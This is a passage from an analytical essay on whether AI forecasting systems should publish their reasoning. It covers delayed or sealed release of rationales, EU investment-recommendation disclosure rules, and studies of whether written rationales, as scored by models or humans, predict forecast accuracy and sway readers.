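But the astrologer gave no reasons, and the prediction still worked. Véliz's general complaint, according to a summary of the TED talk *Beware the Power of Prediction*, is that predictions justify value-laden decisions under the pretence of fact. A bare number is well suited to that. A job applicant who receives only a score has no reasons to dispute, and so can't show that the software misread an unusual CV.

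Véliz's objection therefore counts against publishing the number as well as the reasoning, and probably more against the number. Her remedy is to treat a prediction as an invitation to defy it, which is easier with reasons. If the reasons include the low popularity of nasal sprays, the people running Intercept can try to make the sprays more popular, but they can't tell what to change from 7% alone. Readers should also want to check the reasons when the forecaster has money at stake, such as when a company holds contracts that rise in value if its forecast moves the market.

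Véliz uses a weather app and accepts forecasts about whole populations for purposes such as public health and supply chains. She objects most strongly to predictions about individuals that are used to decide who gets a job, a grant or a prison sentence. But she goes too far when she claims that forecasts of human behaviour become more accurate only because someone is determining what people do. AI systems have improved greatly at forecasting elections and share prices on public benchmarks, and it is hard to believe they did so by controlling voters and markets.

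### Which questions suit a bare number

Prediction markets publish prices without a rationale, and people rely on them because they can check how earlier prices turned out. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers, who found a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. A calibrated forecaster who was equally sure about every question would get those scores by giving the likelier answer 98% and 90% respectively. The 0.02 is so low largely because the answer has become obvious by election day, but 0.09 at three months is still far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

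Readers can also spot a bad forecaster fairly quickly when the questions are short-range. If events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, readers need about 100 such forecasts to notice. A weather service covering many cities issues that many in a few weeks. When a company forecasts the same sort of event repeatedly, publishes every number and keeps the old ones public, a reader with a fixed choice to make loses little by not seeing the reasons. Keeping the reasons private may even help if publishing them would show people how to game the system.

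The case for publishing only the number gets weaker as questions become rarer and more distant, because it is harder to know whether a new question resembles those in the track record. The LessWrong essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* goes further, arguing that a forecaster's average past performance means little to someone making a single high-stakes decision. That is too strong if taken literally, since a well-calibrated 70% is just as good a guide for someone who will use it once.

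A good forecasting record can transfer badly to questions about AI. In 2024 the FutureSearch essay gave Metaculus's Brier score on AI questions as 0.182, worse than its 0.11 on all questions. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. That miss alone proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, and a reader of the rationales might have noticed an assumption that kept failing.

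A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional forecasts either, though these are the ones decision-makers most want. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a system puts the chance of a recession at 30% if the Democrats win an election and 20% if the Republicans do. Democratic policies might cause the difference, or the Democrats might be more likely to win when the economy is already in trouble. Both explanations fit the numbers, but only the first gives a voter worried about recession a reason to vote Republican.

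A probability for a distant one-off event may be based on almost nothing. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of reducing many tangled considerations about whether AI will wipe out humanity to a single made-up probability. Preseen put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 2.2%, and FutureSearch put it at 1%. Alexander, who is about as friendly to AI forecasting as anyone but cared about this cause, admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. Someone who sees only the 1% can't tell whether FutureSearch considered the current campaign for such a treaty or just started from how rarely rival powers sign one.

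## The case for delayed, summarised or restricted release

Most reasons for keeping a rationale private apply only for a while, or only to certain readers. A company that trades on a forecast needs secrecy until it has finished buying. A developer that fears distillation wants to keep its reasoning traces from rivals, but loses little by showing them to an auditor. Companies like these could release their reasoning late, in summary, or to selected people, and keep some of the benefits of publishing.

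### One day's delay at Metaculus

Metaculus began its tournaments for AI systems in July 2024 with the *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark*, which counted a forecast only if the bot also posted a comment explaining it. Metaculus kept each comment private until the question closed, 24 hours after opening, and then made it public.

Keeping the bots' comments private prevented the bots from copying each other. The rules let them use any publicly available forecast, including those on Metaculus itself, so a bot that could see its rivals' comments could have taken their answers. Only the forecast standing at the close counted, so a bot could easily have waited until the last minute and copied the others. Metaculus also hid the crowd's forecast during the 24 hours before the close.

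The delay was only a day, and a question can close long before it is resolved, so outsiders could often read the reasons before the outcome was known. But the delay protected answers much better than methods. Five to ten new questions opened each day, and developers could update their bots during the contest and test them on closed questions. A developer could read on Tuesday how a rival had handled Monday's questions and use the same approach on Wednesday's. Metaculus did let developers keep their prompts and architecture private, because it wanted companies with proprietary systems to enter, but winners had to supply either their code or a description of the bot.

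In its announcement of the series, Metaculus explained that it wanted the rationales for "reasoning transparency" and would not score them for the prize. If judges had awarded points for rationales, developers would have written them to please the judges, and the forecasts might have suffered as well. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%, and a judge who likes decisive arguments takes 0.01 off the Brier score for every ten percentage points in the forecast. The forecaster now wants the lowest value of

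(*p* − 0.7)² − 0.1*p*

which is at *p* = 0.75. The forecaster does best by exaggerating, so the combined score is no longer proper. The drawback of leaving rationales unscored is that nobody earns anything by writing a good one. A bot that posts a vague sentence gets the same score as a bot that posts a careful analysis with the same number.

The basic rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) still require an explanation of each forecast. Developers must also let someone from Metaculus inspect their code. The basic rules don't specify whether comments stay private until the close or whether anyone scores them, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 arrangement remains. For the summer season, developers also had to complete a survey about how their bot works to receive a prize.

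### Sealing a rationale

A company that delays publishing its rationale could improve it in the meantime. If colds halve by 2040 because of a new vaccine, the company could add a paragraph about promising vaccine research and claim it was there all along. Cryptography can prevent this with little effort.

A cryptographic hash function converts any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, which is 64 characters long in the widely used function SHA-256. Even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to recover an unknown text from its code except by guessing.

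To seal a rationale, a company would do the following:

1. Put the question, the probability, the date and the full rationale in one file, and add a long string of random characters.
2. Run the file through SHA-256.
3. Publish the probability and the code at once, somewhere the company can't edit later, along with the date on which it will open the file.
4. On that date, publish the file, including the random characters.

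Anyone can then run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the code published earlier. If the company has changed even a comma, the codes won't match.

The random characters prevent guessing. If a company sealed only a whole-number percentage, a reader could compute the codes for all 101 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A full rationale is much harder to guess, but a short one written from a template might not be.

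A matching code shows that the file existed on the earlier date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the reasons were good, that they produced the forecast, or that the company sealed only one file. A dishonest company could seal four rationales for the 7% forecast, each blaming a different obstacle, and in 2040 open only the one that turned out to be right. The company should therefore publish one code per forecast in a numbered public list and commit to opening every file. It could still refuse to open an embarrassing one, so it would be sensible to leave copies with an outside organisation. If researchers find weaknesses in SHA-256 before 2040, the company should also publish new codes from a newer function.

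Delayed release doesn't help people who need the reasons sooner. Intercept's funders will decide how to spend their money over the next few years, so a rationale released in 2040 would come too late to help them decide whether to fund virology. Bright Line Watch's organisers could check Nancy Lacore's candidacy, and Metaculus could annul a badly worded question, because the rationales were available while the questions were live. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings about five years later, after the people who had to respond to the decisions have already done so.

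A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing its reasoning as soon as secrecy is no longer needed. Metaculus didn't need to wait for the outcome, because nobody could copy an answer after the question closed. A company that trades on its forecasts can likewise publish its reasoning once it has bought. It then gains if other people push up the price, so it would need to tell readers what it holds. Fixing the release date in advance also prevents the company from timing publication to help it sell.

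Delaying publication does less to prevent gaming. Someone who learns from an old rationale which signals a system uses can try to produce those signals for the next question. That risk lasts until the company replaces the system.

### What a summary has to contain

A company could instead publish straight away and leave things out. EU financial law already requires something like this from people who recommend investments. Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation, in the chapter headed *Disclosure Requirements*, obliges them to take reasonable care to present their recommendations objectively and to disclose their interests. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016). Everyone who produces a recommendation must:

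- separate facts from estimates and opinions
- identify the sources that mattered and flag any that may be unreliable
- label forecasts as forecasts and give the main assumptions behind them
- justify the recommendation to the regulator if asked.

Investment firms, analysts and people who present themselves as financial experts must also summarise their method and its assumptions, explain any changes to either, and include a sensitivity analysis showing how the conclusion would change if the assumptions did. They must list their recommendations from the past twelve months, with each price target and the market price at the time, and disclose any net position above 0.5% of the company's shares.

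The regulation makes some allowance for trade secrets. A firm that uses no proprietary model must tell readers where to find "detailed information" about its method, but one that does need only point them to "material information" about the model. The regulation doesn't define "material", so the firm has considerable room to decide what to withhold, although the regulator can still ask it to substantiate the recommendation.

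In the preamble, the European Commission explains that disclosing methods helps investors understand a recommendation and judge whether its producer is consistent. If a company had to report changes to the method behind its AI forecasts, readers would know when it had switched to a new language model.

An AI system's share-price forecast may fall under these rules, depending partly on who publishes it. The law covers "any opinion as to the present or future value or price" of a security if it is meant for the public. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, treats a price target as an implicit recommendation and judges a communication by its substance rather than its label (ESMA, 2022), so calling the target an "AI forecast" wouldn't exempt it. In a 2021 statement about social media, ESMA said the rules also apply to people outside the EU who publish opinions on the price of EU securities.

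The *General Provisions* of the Market Abuse Regulation cover investment firms, banks, independent analysts and anyone whose main business is producing recommendations, even if they only imply that people should buy or sell. The provisions cover anyone else only if they directly propose a particular investment decision.

| What happens | Do the rules on investment recommendations apply? |
|---|---|
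| An investment firm publishes an AI-generated price target for a listed company | Yes |
| A company that mainly sells AI share tips publishes one | Almost certainly |
| A general forecasting service publishes a 70% chance that a share will end the year above €100 | Unclear. It may depend on whether the service counts as an independent analyst |
| The same service publishes a forecast of interest rates | Generally not, unless readers could infer a recommendation about particular securities |
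| A user gets a share-price forecast in private | Probably not, because it isn't meant for the public |

A private forecast can still fall under financial regulation. A service that tailors a recommendation to the user is giving investment advice, which requires a licence, according to ESMA's (2026) factsheet for people who post about investments online.

It is harder to tell whether the rules cover a general forecasting service. ESMA's 2021 statement suggests a broad reading, but a bare probability doesn't directly propose that anyone buy anything. Some of the rules are also hard to apply to AI. For example, a producer must give the name and job title of every person involved in a recommendation. This is simple for a bank's research note, but for a forecast that averages ten runs of a language model, it could mean naming the engineers who built the system or naming nobody.

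Even where the rules don't apply, they are a reasonable template for a summary. They don't require code or a reasoning trace, and an AI system could draft most of the required text in seconds. Many current rationales would not meet the rules. For example, FutureSearch lists 212 sources for the cold forecast without identifying the ones that mattered, and gives four reasons without a sensitivity analysis.

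A company that summarises a forecast's reasoning may leave out the weakest step. A summary of the cold forecast might describe fifty years of failed vaccine research and people's reluctance to use nasal sprays, but omit that the US doesn't count colds. Readers would then misunderstand what the 7% means, even though every sentence was true. European Commission rules address a similar problem by requiring anyone who passes on a summary of someone else's recommendation to label it as a summary, keep it from misleading readers and identify the original. The preamble warns that repeating only some elements of a recommendation can substantially alter it.

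Requiring a sensitivity analysis makes the weak step harder to hide. In the version of the cold forecast where the biology is the weak step, it has a 15% chance of working. If it were certain to work, the forecast would rise from 7% to 47%, but if any one of the other three requirements were certain, the forecast would rise only to 9%. Those four conditional forecasts (probabilities given that something else happens first) would fit on one line and show a virologist that the biology is the step to check. But the company still chooses which assumptions to test, so it could leave a doubtful one out of both the summary and the analysis, and only someone who can see the full text could find the omission.

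### Who sees the rest

A company could publish a summary, give the full rationale to clients who need to question it, and let an auditor see the traces and code. Metaculus's right to inspect the code of bots in its tournaments is a modest version of this.

An auditor could make checks that the public can't make from a rationale alone. With access to all ten runs behind a forecast, the auditor could see whether the summary reflects most of them or only the most presentable one. The auditor could also check whether a published 7% was about 18% before recalibration, and rerun the system to see how much the answer varies.

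Auditors are a good substitute for readers who want to know whether the company is honest, but they are less likely than specialist readers to catch factual errors on unfamiliar subjects. Someone hired to inspect forecasting software probably won't know how far rhinovirus infections fell during the COVID lockdowns, but some virologist who reads a public rationale will.

Companies would also want firm promises of confidentiality before showing anyone their code. Metaculus (2025) disclaims any obligation to keep entries confidential in its general competition rules, which may be acceptable to a hobbyist entering a $50,000 tournament but probably not to a hedge fund. An auditor paid by the company, however, has a reason to be lenient. This is a familiar worry in credit rating, where disclosure rules are meant to let outsiders check the agencies' work.

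Giving clients the full text early can be unfair because everyone else sees only the probability and a summary. The reasons are often worth more to traders than the number, and a client who reads them first can buy before the price moves. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, writes in *Investment recommendations* that the EU rules aim to give everyone "a fair chance of studying and acting on" recommendations. Selling some people the reasons early conflicts with that aim, even where it is legal.

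The advantage also exists outside markets. A political party that buys the full rationale for an election forecast learns which of its opponent's weaknesses weighed heavily in the prediction, while voters see only the summary.

Early access for clients does little harm for a question like the one about colds, because hardly anyone can profit at another person's expense from knowing why nasal sprays are unpopular. For elections and traded assets, it would be better to give the full text only to auditors who agree not to trade on it or pass it on, and then release it to everyone at once. If the company seals each paragraph separately, using different random characters for each, it can open one for a regulator without revealing the others, and the public can later check that the regulator saw the same text.

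## Whether a written rationale shows how good the forecast is

Publishing a rationale helps people judge a forecast only if better rationales tend to come with more accurate forecasts and readers can recognise the better rationales. Past forecasting tournaments are a good place to check because they recorded people's rationales, their probabilities and the outcomes.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

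*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts that came with a written rationale. The forecasts are from a geopolitical tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence. Many of the tournament's 424,764 rationales were stock phrases ("Affirming prior forecast" appears over 37,000 times), so the researchers kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words.

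GPT-4o then read each question, probability and rationale and scored sixty patterns of reasoning as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The researchers had taken the patterns from work on forecasting and psychology, and had predicted whether most of them would correlate with better or worse forecasts. More than 90% of the statistically significant correlations were in the predicted direction.

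To combine the patterns into one score, they used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and drops those that add little to the rest. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every question. The accuracy of a single forecast was

accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

where the crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 people's. A positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd, so nobody looks skilled just for answering easy questions. For the accuracy of a forecaster, they averaged a similar comparison over a season, using only people with at least ten suitable rationales.

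The table gives the correlation (*r*) between the text score and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The older methods mostly count certain types of words, such as negations, or estimate how complex the argument is.

| | Reasoning patterns | Older text methods |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast | .19 | .06 |
| A forecaster over a season | .51 | .39 |

So the text does carry information about accuracy. These are the patterns with the largest weights, where a dash means that LASSO dropped the pattern:

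| Pattern | Weight for a forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The probability fits the text | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Considers how much time is left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | – |
| Looks only for confirming evidence | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Speculates about what "could" or "might" happen | −0.007 | −0.008 |
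| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| The probability doesn't fit the text | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Ignores past cases | – | −0.027 |
| Mostly vague generalities | – | −0.019 |

Some of these patterns would be hard for a person reading a rationale to apply. For example, extreme confidence counts against a forecast but calling the outcome inevitable counts in its favour, and many rationales probably do both. Using statistics or base rates has a weight of only +0.001 in both columns, presumably because the other patterns already capture most of what it adds.

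Checking for the pattern with the largest positive weight requires the probability as well as the text. When a company publishes both, readers can check whether they match, and should be suspicious of a 95% forecast whose rationale describes a close race. But a mismatch doesn't always mean an AI system's forecast is bad. Bridgewater's system corrects its average after the reasoning is finished, turning 70% into 81%, and a correction that makes the number more accurate may also make it fit the text less well.

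The study can't show whether the kind of rationale FutureSearch recommends works better. Fewer than 1% of the rationales broke the question into parts and estimated each one, and fewer than 1% included a sensitivity analysis. The researchers dropped both patterns because they were too rare to analyse.

### One rationale or many

An *r* of .19 is not much use to someone holding a single rationale. Suppose the text score and accuracy both followed bell curves. If a reader took two rationales at random, the one with the higher score would belong to the more accurate forecast with probability

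½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

which is about 56% for *r* = .19. That is slightly better than tossing a coin. For two forecasters, with *r* = .51, it is about 67%.

Luck is part of the problem, because it limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of a single forecast. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster says 10%, and the crowd says 20%. The forecaster beats the crowd by 0.03 if the event doesn't happen, but loses by 0.17 in the one case in ten where it does, despite having given the right probability. Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, which is why the correlation for forecasters is so much higher.

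The text is also much more useful for spotting bad forecasts than for identifying excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by text score. Forecasts in the lowest group did 0.13 worse than the crowd on average, a large gap given that always answering 50% gives an error score of 0.25. By the third group the gap was down to 0.04, and it hardly changed in the higher groups. Across forecasters, as opposed to individual forecasts, accuracy rose with text score over the whole range, but most steeply at the bottom.

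This makes sense if bad forecasts often come from visible mistakes, such as ignoring evidence, while beating the crowd takes knowledge or judgment that a written paragraph doesn't show. Readers can therefore reasonably distrust a forecast with a poor rationale, but they shouldn't prefer a forecast to other decent ones because its rationale is good.

When a forecaster has a track record, it is better evidence than a written rationale. Accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for the text score. For a single forecast, the text score did slightly better, at .16 against .13. Rationales are therefore most useful for judging a forecaster who has no record yet. They might also help with questions that can't be scored for years, but the study has no evidence on this because the tournament's questions stayed open for only weeks or months.

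### Readers reward length

GPT-4o found the information in these rationales, but people did much worse. In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of some of the rationales on a five-point scale. They had already forecast the same questions and used a checklist of good forecasting practice, so they were better prepared than most people would be.

Among the 5,190 rationales with at least three human ratings, the average rating correlated at .07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with .23 for the text score. One person reading alone would probably do even worse than .07, because rationales had about eleven ratings on average and individual raters often disagreed (the correlation between two raters was .33). The gap was smaller when predicting the accuracy of forecasters rather than single forecasts, at .40 for human ratings and .50 for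 the text score, and could be due to chance.

The raters seem to have been impressed by length. Their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count, but length had almost no relationship with a forecast's accuracy (*r* = −.03 in this sample and between −.01 and .01 in the full one). People who habitually wrote more were somewhat better forecasters (*r* = .24), so length over a whole season is some evidence of skill, but a long rationale is no reason to trust a particular forecast.

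Raters got the direction of most patterns right. They liked facts and disliked vagueness and gut feeling. But they overestimated how strongly facts indicate accuracy, and they hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of inaccuracy in a comparable analysis.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because they saw only the text and couldn't check whether it matched the probability, which GPT-4o was also given. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015.

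To rule out memorised outcomes, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a separate experiment, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended. The forecasters and questions were new, and people gave ranges for a quantity instead of a probability. The results held up well:

| | Text score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast (42,809 rationales) | .16 | .19 |
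| A forecaster (2,221 people) | .46 | .33 |

This time human readers did slightly better than the text score at judging single forecasts, but still worse at judging forecasters. The raters had a different task, rating how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecast. That may have made them pay attention to the content instead of a checklist, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in so many ways. Length again correlated strongly with their ratings, at .53, and this time more strongly than any of the reasoning patterns did. These results suggest that groups of readers can get some information from a rationale, but how much varies a lot with the setting.

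### Rationales written by AI

All of this evidence is about human forecasters, who vary widely in how much effort they put into writing. Half of the tournament rationales had 35 words or fewer. Preseen's rationales for Bright Line Watch average 1,513 words, so a reader who rewards length would probably rate nearly all of them highly.

AI rationales also tend to include the features that the researchers had expected to go with accuracy. FutureSearch's rationale for the cold forecast, for example, covers fifty years of past attempts, the time left and how the question would resolve. It would probably score well, but so would almost any rationale from a modern system. If hardly any AI rationales are vague or careless, few will get low scores, and low scores were the most informative about people.

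*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares rationales from human experts estimating risks with rationales from two AI models doing the same task. The humans wrote 234 characters on average, Claude Opus 414 and GPT 736. A language model checked the rationales for 11 reasoning patterns, and GPT used every one more often than the humans did, by an average of 26 percentage points. Yet once the analysis accounted for the task and which panel was answering, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation.

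*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an AI's written rationale shows how good its forecast is. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives each model the same news and market prices for events on Kalshi. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on how they chose sources, extracted evidence, combined it, turned it into a probability and handled uncertainty. The table compares the average of those scores with accuracy on the same sample of 100 events.

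| Model | Reasoning score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.166 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.196 |

The model with clearly the worst reasoning also made the worst forecasts. Among the other four, reasoning quality and accuracy are much more loosely related, similar to the pattern in humans. Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lead mainly to how it combines evidence and turns it into a probability. GPT-5 scored 4.14 on combining evidence and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19, but Gemini was just as accurate on these events. GPT-5 was more accurate on the full set of 1,367 events (0.184 against 0.197), so its better reasoning may reflect a real advantage in forecasting. But GPT-4o matched Gemini on that set with 0.198, despite a reasoning score of only 2.79.

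The models are also more than a year old, and the comparison is between the averages of different models. Stronger models probably write and forecast better for the same reasons. These averages can't show whether a single system's better rationales come with its better forecasts, which is what a reader who uses one system needs to know.

The researchers compared the AI judge's scores with human raters' scores on 170 forecasts and found an average difference of about 0.4 points. This suggests that the judge and people agree on what good reasoning looks like. But because human raters like long rationales so much, this agreement is weak evidence that either can recognise an accurate forecast.

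A written rationale may give a reader little basis for judging a forecast. Before Real Madrid played Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast the result from the same ten sources. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning and a draw 20%, citing Madrid's new coach and line-up problems. Gemini gave 79% and 13%, citing the same problems but treating Madrid's superiority as more important. Both rationales are sensible and well written. The match ended in a draw, which favours GPT-4o, but a reader could not have worked out from either rationale how many percentage points a new coach is worth.

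### When the explanation can be marked right or wrong

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model's reasoning was correct, which is more demanding than judging how good it looks. In each of 71 tasks, the model forecast a data series, such as electricity use, from past data and a piece of text that should change the forecast. For example, the text might explain that a run of zeros came from maintenance, so the model should ignore them. Before making each forecast, the model explained how the text should affect it. A panel of three AI judges compared the explanation with a reference answer that human evaluators had approved.

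The text never cut a model's forecast error by half or more when the model's explanation was wrong, but a correct explanation did not guarantee that improvement. Even the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and cut their error by at least half on only 75% of tasks. In most of the remaining cases, they explained the effect correctly but failed to apply it properly to the numbers.

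Wrong explanations became rare as models got larger, but failures to apply correct ones persisted. If this also holds for forecasts of events, explanations will become less useful for spotting bad forecasts as AI improves, because more of the bad forecasts will come with good explanations. The researchers also had a reference answer for every task, but nobody has one for why colds will or won't halve by 2040.

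*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) found something similar on questions about understanding data series. An AI judge scored how well the model's reasoning supported its answer, giving an average of 4.90 out of 5 when the answer was right and 4.43 when it was wrong. Right answers scored higher in all 12 subject areas, so the score gives some information about whether an answer is right, but a reader who saw 4.43 out of 5 would hardly suspect an error.

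*WorldReasoner* (2026) compares the reasoning behind correct and incorrect forecasts of real events, including the share of key events that the system identified. This comparison is much closer to what a reader needs, but few forecasts remain after the paper removes those whose answers may have leaked into the model's training data, and it treats the results for individual models as exploratory. FutureSearch's public datasets of rationales and answers would allow a larger test. Researchers could score each rationale without seeing the outcome, then check whether the score predicts accuracy within a single system.

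### Training systems to write what scores well

If readers or customers start to rely on a score for rationales, companies will want high scores, and they could raise them without retraining their systems or changing their forecasts. A company could have its system write ten rationales for the same 7% forecast and publish the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the published one will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average draft.

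The patterns in the tournament study are particularly easy to fake. A language model can read the final probability and write a rationale to fit it. It can remove confident phrases, mention the time remaining and add a base rate, whether or not it comes from comparable cases. Once every system does this, readers can no longer use the patterns to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

Even training meant to improve forecasts may change the rationales more than the forecasts. The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some people to a course on probability, which covered base rates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who received no training. The trained group wrote longer rationales (42.5 words against 29.0) and used more statistics and facts, even after an adjustment for length. Over three seasons, the two groups were almost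 equally accurate. The trained group did better in the first season, in line with earlier research on the tournament, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Prophet Arena found much the same with AI. A prompt that made the models explain their reasoning more fully had no significant effect on their Brier scores. Writing a rationale first can even make predictions worse. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) studied models that predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether they will use a voucher. The best predictor was how often a shopper had used vouchers before. When the models wrote a rationale first, the correlation between past use and their predictions fell from .52 to .19, as they gave more weight to plausible details that predicted almost nothing. The rationales remained fluent, so a reader would not have noticed the change.

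*TRACE* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It scores the structure of a model's argument, finds that the score rises with accuracy on standard benchmarks, and reports that rewarding the score in training can improve the model's reasoning. Those benchmarks don't involve forecasting, where a well-structured argument can easily lead to the wrong probability. A developer who rewards structure should therefore also reward accuracy, and check on new questions that the forecasts have improved along with the text.

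An outside assessor could make faking harder by keeping the scoring method private and refitting it regularly to new outcomes. Checking the facts in a rationale would help too, since finding a correct and relevant base rate takes more research than adding just any base rate.

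## How readers change their minds when shown an AI's reasons

Someone who reads the reasons behind a forecast might find a mistake in them and trust the forecast less, or might trust it more simply because it comes with an explanation. Advocates of publishing the reasoning count on the first reaction, while critics such as Véliz fear the second. Researchers can find out which is more common by comparing people's estimates before and after they see an AI's advice.

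The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that colds will halve by 2040, sees FutureSearch's 7%, and changes to 10%. The reader has moved 10 of the 13 percentage points towards the advice, so the weight is 10/13, or about 0.77. The weight is 0 if the reader ignored the advice and 1 if the reader adopted it. The measure doesn't work for a reader who already agreed with the advice, because the denominator is zero.

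A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the reader's errors and the AI's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination uses

best weight = reader's average squared error / (reader's average squared error + AI's average squared error)

When the reader and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.5. A weight of 0.77 is best when the reader's average squared error is about 3.3 times the AI's.

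Anchoring also moves readers towards the AI's forecast, but for a worse reason. An anchored reader moves towards 7% just because they have seen the number, and would move just as far if a broken system had produced it. To distinguish scrutiny from anchoring, researchers have to give people both good and bad advice and check whether they give the bad advice less weight.

### A verdict without reasons

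An AI's answer can change people's minds without any explanation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. On average, they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict.

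People who were already confident hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them most when it contradicted them, which is odd. Suppose the AI is three times as likely to say "over 21" about someone who is over 21 as about someone who isn't. By Bayes' rule, that verdict should raise a 50% estimate that someone is over 21 to 75%, but a 5% estimate only to about 14%. Participants instead changed their estimates less when they started in the middle of the scale than when they started at the end the AI contradicted. Telling them how accurate the AI was didn't remove the pattern.

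A forecast given without reasons may therefore have the most influence on the readers who disagreed with it most. The effect could be weaker for forecasts than for faces, since people may sensibly distrust their quick judgment of a photograph more than a political view they have held for years.

### Adding reasons to the same advice

To separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the advice, an experiment must keep the advice the same and vary only the explanation. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, did this with 400 South Korean employees in spring 2024. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended division, and could then revise their own. Half also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

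The recommendation came in two versions, one riskier than the other. The researchers measured its influence as the share of the difference between the versions that appeared in people's final portfolios. That share was 32% without the paragraph and 41% with it, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the gap is about −4 to 22 percentage points, so the paragraph may have had no effect, or it may have made the recommendation two-thirds more influential.

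Most people gave the advice some weight but kept much of their original plan. The average weight of advice was 0.41, counting the 19% who changed nothing. Some of the resistance seems to come from overconfidence. Only 3% of participants had an original portfolio with both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but 27% believed they did. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about this belief after the decision, though, so some people may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

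Because a pension has no single right answer, this experiment can't show whether reasons make people better judges of advice. An experiment with house prices is more useful for that. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate the sale prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. People saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that only an AI could make much use of them. One AI used all six facts, and another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people could understand.

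Some participants saw the AI's price with no explanation. Others also saw a table showing how many dollars each fact had added to or subtracted from that price. A third group saw the same table with highlights on the facts where the AI was likely to have information that people lacked. The results below give the distance from the AI's estimate within which three-quarters of people's final estimates fell, as a share of the house's actual price.

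| Explanation | Distance from the six-fact AI | Distance from the four-fact AI | Fall in error, six-fact AI | Fall in error, four-fact AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Table | 22% | 22% | 5.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Table with highlights | 25% | 26% | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

The plain table moved people's predictions closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate, as one would expect if people were deferring to it. The highlights didn't move predictions closer overall, but they improved accuracy when the AI had information that people lacked. When it had no such information, people did worse with the highlights than with no explanation.

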